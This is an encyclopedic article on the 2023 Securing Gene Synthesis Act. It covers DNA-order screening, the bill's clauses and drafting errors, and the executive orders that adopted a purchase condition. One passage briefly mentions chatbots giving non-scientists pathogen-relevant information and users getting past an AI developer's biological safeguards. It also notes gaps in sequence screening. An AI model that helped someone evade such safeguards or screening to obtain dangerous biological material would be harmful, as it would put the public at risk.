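# The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, the 2023 Markey–Eshoo bill

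## Gene synthesis, voluntary screening and why the bill was introduced

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was a bill in the United States Congress that would have required companies that sell custom-made DNA, and makers of machines that print it, to screen for misuse. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced it in July 2023 as S. 2400 in the Senate and H.R. 4702 in the House. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would have written and enforced the rules, and buyers spending federal money could have bought synthetic DNA only from suppliers that HHS had at least provisionally verified. The bill died in committee. Congress Docket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) lists no action on the Senate version after its referral on 19 July 2023, and the House version stopped at a health subcommittee two days later, according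 to ProPublica's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023).

### How a DNA order works

Gene synthesis makes DNA or RNA with a chosen sequence from chemical building blocks, without copying an existing sample. Researchers rely on it for experiments and for developing vaccines and drugs. Most of them buy synthetic DNA or RNA from a provider, a company that makes or distributes it.

*Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), written for Congress by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes how an order is handled in the best case. A researcher designs a sequence and sends it to a provider. The provider or its contractor checks the sequence, then the researcher. If both look acceptable, the provider makes the DNA and ships it. If not, the provider refuses the order and may alert the authorities. In many cases, according to the paper, no screening happens.

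Sequence screening checks what the customer wants made. Software compares the order with a database of known genetic sequences and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order and a specialist at the company reviews it. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (Williams and Kane, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that a harmful sequence unlike anything known would not produce a match.

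In customer screening, the provider confirms the customer's identity, checks the name against government lists of barred buyers and, if the sequence was flagged, asks for evidence of a legitimate use, such as an institutional affiliation or a research plan. A flag proves little by itself, since developers of vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses, so someone has to review each case, which takes time. An industry representative told Williams and Kane that at least one company kept a team of PhD-level staff to review flagged orders, at a cost of more than 1% of its bottom line.

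A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can print its own DNA, so no outside provider reviews the sequence or the person who wants it. Screening then has to happen when the manufacturer sells the machine, or inside the machine each time somebody uses it.

As of late 2024, benchtop synthesizers were no substitute for a provider. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, described a $292,000 model from the company DNA Script that made strands of up to 120 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Forecasters consulted by the institute gave September 2028 as their median date for a machine that could make strands of 5,000 nucleotides, with the middle half of their estimates running from August 2027 to May 2030. Their median forecast for sales of such machines was 54 worldwide. Existing providers sell close to cost, so benchtop machines may never displace them. But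 a small market is also easier to regulate early, while there are few manufacturers, and Williams and Kane put rules for benchtop machines first among their recommendations to the federal government. When the institute wrote, the only laws that applied to the machines were export controls, which don't cover sales within the United States.

### The rules in July 2023

Worry about misuse goes back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In 2006, *Guardian* journalists caused controversy by showing how easily they could order a piece of smallpox DNA to a residential address. In 2009, before the government acted, a group of providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to a common protocol for checking orders and customers,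 including a shared database of regulated pathogens.

The IGSC's coverage of the market is uncertain. The consortium and others say that about 80% of DNA orders are screened. Williams and Kane found no hard evidence for this figure, but thought it reasonable because the ten largest companies were members. Membership is voluntary, and GeneWiz, a large provider that the consortium was trying to recruit, had not joined because its margins were too thin to pay for a screening operation.

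HHS issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010. It recommended that providers screen every customer, screen double-stranded DNA of 200 base pairs or more against the lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and follow up when either check raised a concern. HHS had still not updated the guidance by July 2023, as the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper noted in *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), a summary of a rival bill.

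No binding federal law required gene synthesis providers to screen their orders. The select agent rules governed who could possess, use or transfer 68 listed pathogens and toxins, and export rules governed what could leave the country, so a provider could break the law by shipping a regulated agent to the wrong person. Williams and Kane noted some debate over whether HHS could extend the select agent rules to more sequences, but HHS did not seem to think it could. They therefore expected broader screening to require either an act of Congress or a much longer list of agents.

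The voluntary system also put careful companies at a disadvantage. As the price of DNA fell, screening became a larger share of the cost of filling an order, and a provider that skipped it could charge less. Gronvall, in *Testimony of Gigi Gronvall on AB70*, told California legislators that a uniform requirement would remove this disadvantage. The argument helps explain why leading companies and their trade association, unusually for an industry, asked for regulation. Some later evidence of the gap in screening comes from *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in support of a newer bill. It cites tests in which several US companies shipped fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking any questions.

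California had already tried to mandate screening. Assembly Bill 70 passed the state assembly 67–0 and the senate 35–0 in September 2021, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *Gene synthesis providers* (2021). From January 2025 it would have required every provider and equipment manufacturer operating in the state either to belong to the IGSC or to satisfy the state health department that its screening was as good. Governor Gavin Newsom (2021) vetoed it that October. Williams and Kane, citing reports, attribute the veto to fears that federal law would override the state's. In his own veto message, Newsom first objected that the state would have had to collect fees from companies before the program existed. He then questioned whether a "patchwork" of state and federal rules was the best answer to an international problem. In 2022 California enacted a milder law under which its state university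 system would write guidance on buying from providers that take precautions.

Newsom's second objection was in effect an argument for a federal bill, and by early 2023 the main parts of one had been proposed. Williams and Kane recommended legally requiring all providers to screen. If that met too much opposition, they proposed requiring recipients of federal research money to buy only from providers that screen, an idea a federal advisory board had suggested in 2006. Markey and Eshoo put both measures into one bill five months after Williams and Kane made their recommendations.

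In October 2023, three months after the bill's introduction, HHS replaced its 2010 guidance with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which was also voluntary. The new guidance covered RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as double-stranded DNA. It asked manufacturers of benchtop machines to sell only to customers they had verified as legitimate, and it urged companies to look beyond the official lists and screen for any sequence known to make an organism more harmful. The 2022 draft had proposed screening all sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, because laboratories had become better at joining short pieces into long ones. The final version kept the threshold at 200 and recommended lowering it to 50 within three years.

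### The bills of July 2023 and the argument from AI

Markey and Eshoo announced the bill in a joint "health security agenda", alongside a measure on the health effects of nuclear war. The Pandora Report (2023), a biodefense newsletter from George Mason University, reproduced their case for the bill, which was that gene synthesis is a common and useful technique, that concern is growing that somebody could use it to create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and that compulsory screening would protect the public while leaving science and industry free to work. Neither that case nor the text of the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) mentions AI.

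Four organizations endorsed the bill, according to the Pandora Report: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, argued in the announcement that a mandate would lower the risk of someone making a dangerous virus from scratch and ensure that "responsible companies are not disadvantaged by doing the right thing."

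The same week, Markey introduced two other bills, both on AI, with Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), S. 2399, would have directed the HHS official in charge of emergency preparedness to assess whether advances in AI, including open-source and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens or chemical weapons, intentionally or accidentally. Eshoo led the House version, H.R. 4704, with the Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists one more Republican and two more Democrats as sponsors. Budd led the second bill, S. 2346, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), which would have given HHS 180 days to write a plan for responding to the misuse of AI. Both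 bills would have put duties only on the government, not on AI developers or DNA companies.

The sponsors pointed to the risks of AI in arguing for both bills. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) cited warnings that AI might let malicious people design dangerous weapons "with limited technical knowledge". Eshoo said in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity* that AI without safeguards could be used to design new lethal agents or bring back some of history's worst pathogens. In October 2022, she had urged the White House to address AI's biosecurity risks. The four organizations that backed the gene synthesis bill also endorsed the risk assessment bill. Markey introduced S. 2400 alone, without Budd, who had joined Hickenlooper's rival bill on gene synthesis.

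The bills shared sponsors and endorsers and came out in the same week in July, but the link between them was still mostly implicit. Inglesby (2023) made it explicit that November in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, telling a Senate subcommittee chaired by Markey that AI models could speed up the step from a digital design to a physical organism, and that DNA suppliers operate at that step. He asked Congress to authorize HHS to require every American buyer, federally funded or not, to use only suppliers that screen. He called the evidence preliminary but described the early technical studies he had seen as "quite worrying".

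The best-known public study from 2023 was a small one by Emily Soice and colleagues, which grew out of a classroom exercise. The Office of Senator Edward Markey evidently cited it in *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), when the two senators reintroduced their strategy bill that February. The office said work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training develop potential pandemic viruses. The study examined what chatbots would tell non-scientists, but nobody attempted any laboratory work, so it was evidence about access to information and much weaker evidence about what a novice could do.

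AI models have improved greatly since then, and their developers now treat biological misuse as one of the main dangers of their products. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in November 2026, reports that Anthropic named biological weapons as one of four risks for which governments should require testing, and that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some users had got past its safeguards. They were working scientists, and the company did not allege that they meant harm. The research service cites no case of a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. It also notes that a design from an AI model may not work, and that someone has to synthesize and test it to find out.

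That last point favors screening, since a design on a computer harms nobody until someone has the DNA. However, the commission's staff thought screening would mostly catch accidental orders and unsophisticated buyers, because a capable group could make its own material. They also warned that a mandate in the United States alone might push customers abroad. Inglesby estimated that about 60% of the market was outside the United States. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, AI could also design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would fail to detect. In April 2024 the commission's staff had judged that the technology of the day probably couldn't do this.

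## What the bill would have required

The seven-page draft of the Securing Gene Synthesis Act on Markey's website would have added clauses to section 351A of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 262a), the law under which HHS regulates select agents, rather than set up a separate program. Much of what the bill would have done therefore depends on what that law already contained.

### The select agent law

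Congress enacted section 351A in 2002, and its current text appears in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. Subsection (a) requires HHS to keep a list of agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Subsection (b) requires rules on transferring them, and subsection (c) requires rules on possessing and using them. Anyone who holds a listed agent must register, and the Attorney General checks the people with access against criminal, immigration and national security databases.

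The bill's main provisions would have been added to (b)(2), a single clause that requires HHS to establish and enforce "safeguard and security measures to prevent access to such agents and toxins" for terrorism or other crimes. The bill would have added "including by" followed by six new duties.

Putting the synthesis rules under (b)(2) would have let HHS enforce them through civil penalties and inspections, although the bill mentions neither. The statute set the maximum penalty for each violation of a regulation under (b) or (c) at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company or institution. Inflation adjustments had raised those amounts to $435,272 and $870,549 by January 2026, according to HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). HHS may also inspect anyone subject to the regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety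 and Biosecurity* (August 2024) found no overarching federal law on the subject with enforceable penalties, apart from the select agent program. HHS had based its voluntary 2010 guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on a different part of the act, section 301.

HHS does use the penalties. HHS OIG's *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018) describes a company that agreed to pay $100,000 after the department's inspector general alleged that it had sent a select toxin to an unregistered buyer. However, HHS would have had to rewrite its penalty regulation to cover DNA companies that skipped screening. The regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Basis for civil money penalties* reproduces, covers only people who possess, use, receive or transfer select agents, and those companies might never have done so.

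The law already regulated some synthetic DNA. The current regulation, eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, treats nucleic acids as select agents if they can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. It does the same for synthetic nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or laboratory system can produce the toxin from them. Shipping either to an unauthorized buyer is illegal, no matter who pays, so *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* concludes that providers must at least screen for regulated sequences. But a fragment of a virus that cannot produce the virus by itself is generally not a select agent, and no rule requires companies to look for such fragments, a duty the bill would have added.

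### The six duties

The Senate text lists six things that HHS would have had to do by regulation:

- (A) assess the uncertainties, risks, costs and benefits of different protocols or rules for reducing misuse;
- (B) determine which of them could detect potential misuse with benefits larger than their costs;
- (C) require gene synthesis providers "or" manufacturers of gene synthesis equipment to implement screening protocols;
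- (D) verify, or provisionally verify, that these companies comply;
- (E) assess, collect and waive fees for enforcing the screening rule;
- (F) require federal agencies, and any entity receiving federal funds, to buy synthetic DNA and equipment only from companies verified under (D).

Clauses (A) and (B) could have caused trouble, though they look like routine analysis. HHS could have estimated the cost of screening from companies' accounts, but nobody has a reliable figure for the benefit, which is a reduction in the already small chance of a very large disaster. A company that objected to the rule could have argued that HHS had not shown that the benefits exceeded the costs. It is also unclear what would have happened if HHS had found no protocol that passed the test, since (C) would still have instructed it to require screening.

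Clause (C) is the mandate, and it applies to the seller regardless of who the customer is or where the money comes from. Because the clause joins providers and equipment makers with "or", HHS could have argued that regulating either group was enough. But clause (D) calls for verification of providers "and" manufacturers, so the drafters probably wanted both regulated.

The purchase condition in (F) applies to any buyer that receives federal funds, whether or not it uses those funds for the purchase. A university with one federal grant would have had to use verified suppliers even for an order that a private donor paid for. The funds need not be for research either, so the clause, read literally, would cover a company with a federal contract unrelated to biology.

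Because every provider would already have had to screen, (F) would have been useful mainly against companies that HHS could not easily inspect or fine, especially foreign ones. Federal grantees and contractors make up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA, according to a 2015 J. Craig Venter Institute report cited by Epstein and colleagues, so a supplier without verification would have lost much of the market. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, makes the same case for purchase conditions in countries that spend heavily on research, but notes that they don't affect buyers outside the public funding system. Berman adds that such conditions need a certification scheme, since compliance is otherwise hard to check. Clause (D) would have supplied one, though the bill does not define "provisionally verified" or limit how long a company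 could keep that status.

The purchasing condition for universities could not have worked until HHS had written the screening rule and verified at least some suppliers against it. The bill contains no transition period, so HHS would probably have used provisional verification in the interim.

### Could the rule have covered unlisted organisms?

The new duties would have been part of a clause about "such agents and toxins", meaning those on the HHS list, which omits some obvious dangers. The list includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, but it includes SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19, only as hybrids that carry virulence factors from the older virus. Horsepox isn't listed either. In 2018 Canadian scientists published a method for building it from synthetic DNA, and Epstein and colleagues write that a similar strategy would probably work for smallpox.

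On a narrow reading, HHS could have required screening only to keep people from obtaining listed agents. Providers would still have had to check every order above the minimum length, since they can't know in advance which ones would need flagging. But they would have had to flag only matches that could help someone obtain a listed agent. HHS might have justified including horsepox by arguing that it offers a route to smallpox. That argument would be much harder to make for a dangerous virus with no listed relative.

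The broader reading relies on (C), which refers to the "misuse" of gene synthesis products without mentioning the list. The bill defines those products to include custom DNA and RNA from any organism. If the drafters had meant (C) to cover only listed agents, they could easily have said so.

The narrow reading fits the grammar better, because "including by" introduces ways of doing what the clause already requires, though the broad reading fits the bill's stated purpose of "reducing the risks in gene synthesis products". HHS could have required companies to screen for listed agents, including fragments of them, with little legal risk, but a rule that went much further would have been open to challenge in court. The bill would therefore have only partly settled the old debate about how far HHS's powers extend.

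HHS could have added organisms to the list instead, but that would also have required registration and background checks for laboratories working with them, a heavy burden when the organism is a common research virus. The Department of Agriculture keeps its own list under a different law, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*, and the bill did not change that law. The eCFR lists anthrax and Nipah virus as "overlap" agents, which both departments regulate, but pathogens that threaten only livestock or crops would have been outside the narrow reading.

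Even for listed organisms, the bill left HHS to decide which sequences count. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* describes the tradeoff in that decision. A cautious interpretation of the rules makes DNA more expensive because staff have to review more matches, while a narrow one may let dangerous orders through.

### The definitions

The bill defines a "gene synthesis product" as custom single-stranded or double-stranded DNA or RNA that is made from scratch and is longer than a "screening threshold". This threshold is the minimum length at which screening gives enough information for "an unambiguous analysis of such product's potential misuse". The bill doesn't specify a number.

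A definition by function would have kept the length threshold out of the law, so HHS could have changed it as the technology changed, without going back to Congress. That was an advantage because HHS had conceded in 2010 that the 200-base-pair figure in its guidance was arbitrary, and the *Guardian*'s smallpox fragment was only 78 base pairs long. In *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to be more explicit and write into law a process for continually updating the screening rules.

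The word "unambiguous" is a problem because even a long sequence from a dangerous virus can't by itself show whether the buyer means to misuse it. Berman points out that short pieces that look harmless can be joined into something dangerous. Taken literally, the definition favors a high threshold, although many experts wanted a lower one. It also doesn't assign anyone to set the threshold, but HHS would presumably have done so in its regulation.

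The threshold would also have determined which machines the bill covered. The bill defined "gene synthesis equipment" as anything that can produce gene synthesis product, "regardless of the technical mechanism", so manufacturers could not have escaped the rule by inventing a new chemistry. But a machine that can't make strands longer than the threshold would not have counted as gene synthesis equipment. DNA Script's machine, which makes strands of up to 120 nucleotides, would have been covered with a threshold of 50 and exempt with a threshold of 200.

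The bill defines a "gene synthesis provider" as anyone who creates such a product for delivery to a customer in the United States, wherever it is made, so foreign companies with American customers would have had to screen. The term also covers distributors in the United States and anyone who makes DNA for another party "inside and outside of the entity" (presumably meaning "inside or outside"). A university facility that makes DNA for the university's own laboratories would therefore have been a provider. The bill is less clear about American companies' sales abroad. The delivery clause covers only customers in the United States, so HHS would have had to rely on the distributor clause.

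There are three exemptions for providers:

- An entity making DNA for its own use is exempt, but only if the sequence has already been screened under the law.
- A company that makes DNA as a step toward another product is exempt unless it gives the DNA itself to the end user.
- HHS may exempt any class of entity after considering the costs and benefits.

The last exemption would have given HHS a lot of discretion. HHS could have excused small companies, for example, and their competitors might then have complained about the same price disadvantage the bill was supposed to remove. HHS would have had no equivalent power to exempt equipment manufacturers.

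The bill also excludes the short strands that laboratories use to copy DNA, individual nucleotides, and sequencing byproducts that are useless for assembly. It excludes DNA that a company clones or assembles from existing material without access to the design.

### The funding penalty and other faults

To enforce the purchase condition, the bill would have let HHS revoke an entity's federal research funding or withhold it until the entity complied. But the penalty applies to violations of "subsection (b)(2)(E)", which is the fees clause. Read literally, the bill would have let HHS cut off research funding to a company that refused to pay its fees, but not to a university that bought from an unverified supplier.

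The drafters almost certainly meant (F). The House text has an "and" at the end of both (D) and (E). Since "and" normally comes before the last item in a list, the purchase condition was probably (E) in an earlier draft, and somebody then seems to have inserted the fees clause without updating the reference. Markey's draft has the same stray "and". The printed Senate bill doesn't, so someone had corrected the list but not the reference.

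The bill would have put the funding penalty in subsection (e)(1), which concerns people who handle listed agents, at the end of a sentence about enforcing their duties through the registration system. Most laboratories that order DNA have no reason to register, so even with the letter in the reference corrected, a university could have argued that the penalty didn't apply to it.

These faults would have weakened the purchase condition, though HHS could still have enforced it by fining the university. The ordinary civil penalty applies to any person who violates a regulation under subsection (b). But for a large institution, a fine of less than a million dollars is a much smaller threat than losing all its federal research money.

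The bill set no deadline for the regulation. By contrast, when Congress created section 351A in 2002, it gave HHS 180 days to issue an interim rule, which would take effect 60 days later. The only date in the 2023 bill is 1 January 2026, the deadline for HHS to report to Congress on how the agencies that fund or conduct life sciences research were complying. HHS could have submitted that report before finishing the screening rule.

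The last amendment would have removed the end date from section 351A's authorization of "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2023 through 2027. The change would have applied to the whole select agent program as well as to synthesis. It would not have provided money, since Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

The bill omits several parts of a working screening system. The industry's protocol includes customer screening, record-keeping, reporting and the refusal of suspicious orders, while the bill mentions only "screening protocols to detect misuse". HHS could reasonably have included customer checks under that wording, since whether an order is misuse depends partly on who placed it. Record-keeping would also have been easy to justify, because the 2010 guidance already recommended keeping records for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession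 of biological agents. Hickenlooper's rival bill, which would only have updated the guidance, explicitly mentioned record-keeping.

The more serious omission is a duty to report worrying orders. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) noted in *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) that the law did not require a provider to do anything about such an order. HHS suggested in its guidance that providers refuse the order and tell the FBI. Without a duty to report, a customer turned away by one company could try another. HHS might have added this duty under its general power to prevent access to listed agents, but the bill didn't require it to.

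### Three buyers

Suppose the bill had passed, and HHS had issued its rule and verified some suppliers. Three example purchases show how the mandate and the purchase condition would have worked together.

The bill's purchase condition would have added most when a federally funded university ordered a gene from a company abroad. The company would have had to screen the order because it was delivering to an American customer, but if it ignored the rule, HHS might have had little practical means of inspecting or fining it. HHS could, however, have fined the university, which would have been allowed to buy only from companies HHS had verified, even when paying with private money.

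A start-up with only private funding orders the same gene from a company in Boston. The company has to screen the order just as it would for the university, and HHS can inspect and fine it if it doesn't. The start-up has no duties, so if it uses a cheaper foreign supplier that doesn't screen, only the supplier breaks the rule. This is the largest gap in the bill's coverage of ordinary orders, and it isn't trivial. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding.

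The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer would need a screening protocol if the machine could make strands above the threshold and HHS had applied the mandate to equipment makers. Only laboratories with federal funds would have to buy from a verified manufacturer. The bill doesn't specify whether the manufacturer would have to check the buyer once, at the sale, or check every sequence the machine prints. *Screening State of Play* reports from interviews that two new manufacturers were considering the stricter approach, in which the machine sends each sequence to the company for screening before printing anything.

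The own-use exemption supports the same conclusion, since it covers only sequences that have already been screened. But a researcher who prints DNA for her own experiment has no customer and supplies no other party, so she may not be a provider, in which case she wouldn't need the exemption. She probably is a provider if she prints it for a colleague.

Most of these requirements would not have applied to second-hand machines, because the purchase condition covers equipment bought "from a manufacturer", and a laboratory selling its old synthesizer isn't a manufacturer. The manufacturers in *Screening State of Play* planned to be the only source of the chemicals their machines need, which would partly address this gap by letting them keep track of a machine after it was resold.

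## The executive orders that adopted the purchase condition

On 30 October 2023, about three months after Markey and Eshoo introduced the bill, President Joe Biden adopted a version of its purchase condition in Executive Order 14110, a long order about AI. Section 4.4(b) dealt with synthetic DNA and RNA, on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. A president can't create a new regulatory program for private companies without authority from Congress, but he can usually tell agencies what conditions to attach to research grants. Biden relied on that power, so the order could influence suppliers only through their customers.

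### What Biden told the agencies to do

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave work to four parts of the government:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), part of the White House, had 180 days to write a framework that would encourage providers to screen. It had to cover how to identify dangerous sequences, how to verify that screening works, and how companies should check customers and report suspicious activity.
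- The Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had the same 180 days to start working with industry on technical specifications, secure databases of dangerous sequences, and methods for assessing whether a company complies.
- Agencies that fund life sciences research had 180 days from the framework's release to make it a condition of funding that recipients buy from suppliers that follow it.
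- The Department of Homeland Security also had 180 days from the release, in its case to design stress tests of companies' screening. It then had to report the results to White House officials every year.

The order was stricter than the bill on timing, because it gave OSTP 180 days to release the framework, while the bill set no deadline for its main rule. The 180 days ended on Saturday, 27 April 2024, and OSTP released the framework on Monday, 29 April.

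### The 2024 framework

The framework formally bound only recipients of federal funding for life sciences research, who had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers could choose not to follow the framework, but they would lose those customers.

A provider that wanted to keep its federally funded customers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect its data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a table of these duties. At first, providers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. A stretch counted as a "sequence of concern" if its closest match was a select agent or, for international orders, a pathogen or toxin on the Commerce Department's export control list. Sequences that also occur, letter for letter, in an unregulated organism were exempt. From 13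 October 2026, the length would fall to 50 nucleotides, and providers would also have to look for sequences known to make an organism more harmful, even if the organism was on neither list.

These dates followed the voluntary guidance that HHS issued in October 2023. The framework's main contribution was to give researchers a financial reason to care whether their suppliers followed the guidance.

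The rules for benchtop synthesizers mainly covered their sale. Manufacturers had to make sure that buyers were legitimate and report suspicious attempts to buy a machine.

Verification was the weakest part. Biden's order had suggested that a supplier could show compliance through an "attestation", and OSTP adopted this, so suppliers vouched for themselves. Molecular Assemblies' three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* declares that the company complies and promises to update the statement if that changes. Buyers had little other evidence of compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for researchers, *Customers* (2024), told them to look for suppliers that had attested, and the center kept a public list of those suppliers.

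OSTP tightened the process slightly in September 2024. According to the revision notes in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), an authorized company representative had to sign the attestation, and the company had to renew it by 1 January each year and tell customers if it stopped complying. Suppliers also had to check every customer's identity. For orders containing a sequence of concern, they had to verify that the customer had a legitimate use, unless the sequence posed no known risk. OSTP also gave researchers a grace period, moving the start of the purchase condition from 26 October 2024 to 26 April 2025.

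### How the framework compared with the bill

| | The bill | The 2024 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | New clauses in section 351A of the Public Health Service Act | Conditions on research funding, under an executive order |
| Suppliers covered | All that deliver to US customers, plus equipment makers | Those that want customers with federal life sciences funding |
| Buyers covered | Any entity with federal funds | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
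| Verification | By HHS, at least provisionally | By the supplier itself |
| Minimum length | Left to HHS | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 |
| Penalties | Civil fines, and loss of research funding (with a drafting error) | Loss of customers for suppliers; ordinary grant remedies for buyers |
| Needed to repeal it | An act of Congress | A decision by the president |

The largest difference, shown in the second row, is that the bill would have legally required suppliers with only private customers to screen. Under the framework, such a supplier could ignore screening entirely and keep its price advantage.

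Verification mattered more under the framework than it would have under the bill, because the framework had few other ways to enforce compliance. OSTP had no power to inspect or fine a company. Homeland Security's stress tests might have exposed a supplier that attested falsely, but the order only required the department to report the results within the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the reliance on self-attestation in its July 2025 recommendations to OSTP. A grantee that bought from an ineligible supplier breached its grant terms. Agencies can normally withhold money or end a grant for such a breach, but it seems unlikely that many would have done so over an order of DNA.

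The framework was better designed in other respects. It included the reporting and record-keeping that the bill left out, and it gave a number for the minimum length. It also avoided the bill's uncertainty about unlisted organisms, because agencies setting conditions on grants didn't have to rely on the select agent law.

Under the framework, the federally funded university from the earlier example could have ordered its gene from the company abroad only if the company had attested. The bill would have required the university to wait for HHS to verify the company. It is less clear whether the framework would have covered a purchase the university made with private money. OSTP's announcement referred to "recipients of federal R&D funds", which could mean everything a recipient buys, while the Johns Hopkins center addressed its advice to researchers whose work had federal support. Americans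 for Responsible Innovation asked OSTP to make the replacement framework cover entire institutions, which suggests that it did not think the original clearly did.

The framework required nothing of the privately funded start-up or the Boston company it ordered from. If the Boston company had attested so that it could sell to universities, it would probably have screened the start-up's order too, since running two systems would be awkward. But a company with only private customers had no need to attest. The bill would have required both sellers to screen.

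A laboratory with federal life sciences funding had to buy benchtop synthesizers from a manufacturer that had attested, and the manufacturer had to check that the laboratory was legitimate. A private laboratory without that funding could have bought from anyone.

### Did the order come from the bill?

In a statement that Congresswoman Julia Brownley's office released in April 2024, Markey said the order "advances key safety measures for gene synthesis technology that I included in" the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and that he would keep trying to pass the bill.

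The statement accompanied a letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, dated 1 April 2024, four weeks before the framework came out. Brownley, a California Democrat, led the letter. Five Democrats and five Republicans signed it, and Markey was the only senator. Eshoo did not sign, but Crenshaw, her Republican partner on the AI risk assessment bill, did.

The signers supported the order's screening framework and purchasing restrictions. They asked for money for infrastructure, including a secure federal database of dangerous sequences and an industry database through which companies could warn each other about alarming orders. The industry database would have dealt with customers who are turned away by one company and try another, a problem the bill did not address. The signers also wanted more investment in checking customers, especially foreign ones, and suggested banks' "know your customer"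 rules as a possible model.

They next asked for confidential stress tests, with reports twice a year rather than once. The tests would include attempts to order dangerous sequences from companies, as well as checks of benchtop machines and cybersecurity. Finally, they asked the government to work with allies on common standards. According to the letter, companies' most common concern by far was the lack of international harmonization.

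Thirteen organizations and companies supported the letter, including three of the bill's four endorsers (the Institute for Progress, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins center) and two companies that sell synthetic DNA or services based on it, Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks. Some of the others, such as Aclid, sell screening software and stood to gain customers from a screening requirement.

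None of this proves that the White House drew the order from the bill. Markey said only that the order advanced measures that were also in his bill, not that his bill was the source, and he had an obvious interest in drawing the connection. The letter doesn't mention the bill. Another plausible explanation for the resemblance is that both drew on older proposals. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the government's biosecurity advisers had been recommending mandatory screening for decades. The purchase condition was just as familiar by 2023. The bill may have helped keep the idea in front of officials, but there is no direct evidence of that.

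### Revocation and a missed deadline

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as a note in the U.S. Code records. Three days later he issued another order on AI, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

When Trump revoked the order to write the framework, OSTP had already written it and funding agencies had begun to put it into their terms. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that documents from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy still referred to the framework, and that it was still on an HHS website in May 2025. So the purchase condition apparently took effect as planned on 26 April 2025, despite the revocation.

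Nine days later, on 5 May 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which was mainly about "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. He also used it to direct OSTP to revise or replace the synthesis framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's wording, which kept Biden's call for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening and added that the approach should be "commonsense".

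The substantive change was in enforcement. Section 4(b) of Trump's order, as summarized in Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave OSTP 90 days to produce a framework with enforcement mechanisms and a review at least every four years. Section 5 went further than anything in Biden's order by giving OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, including screening, and to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the necessary powers. The Trump administration therefore recognized early on that grant conditions might not be enough.

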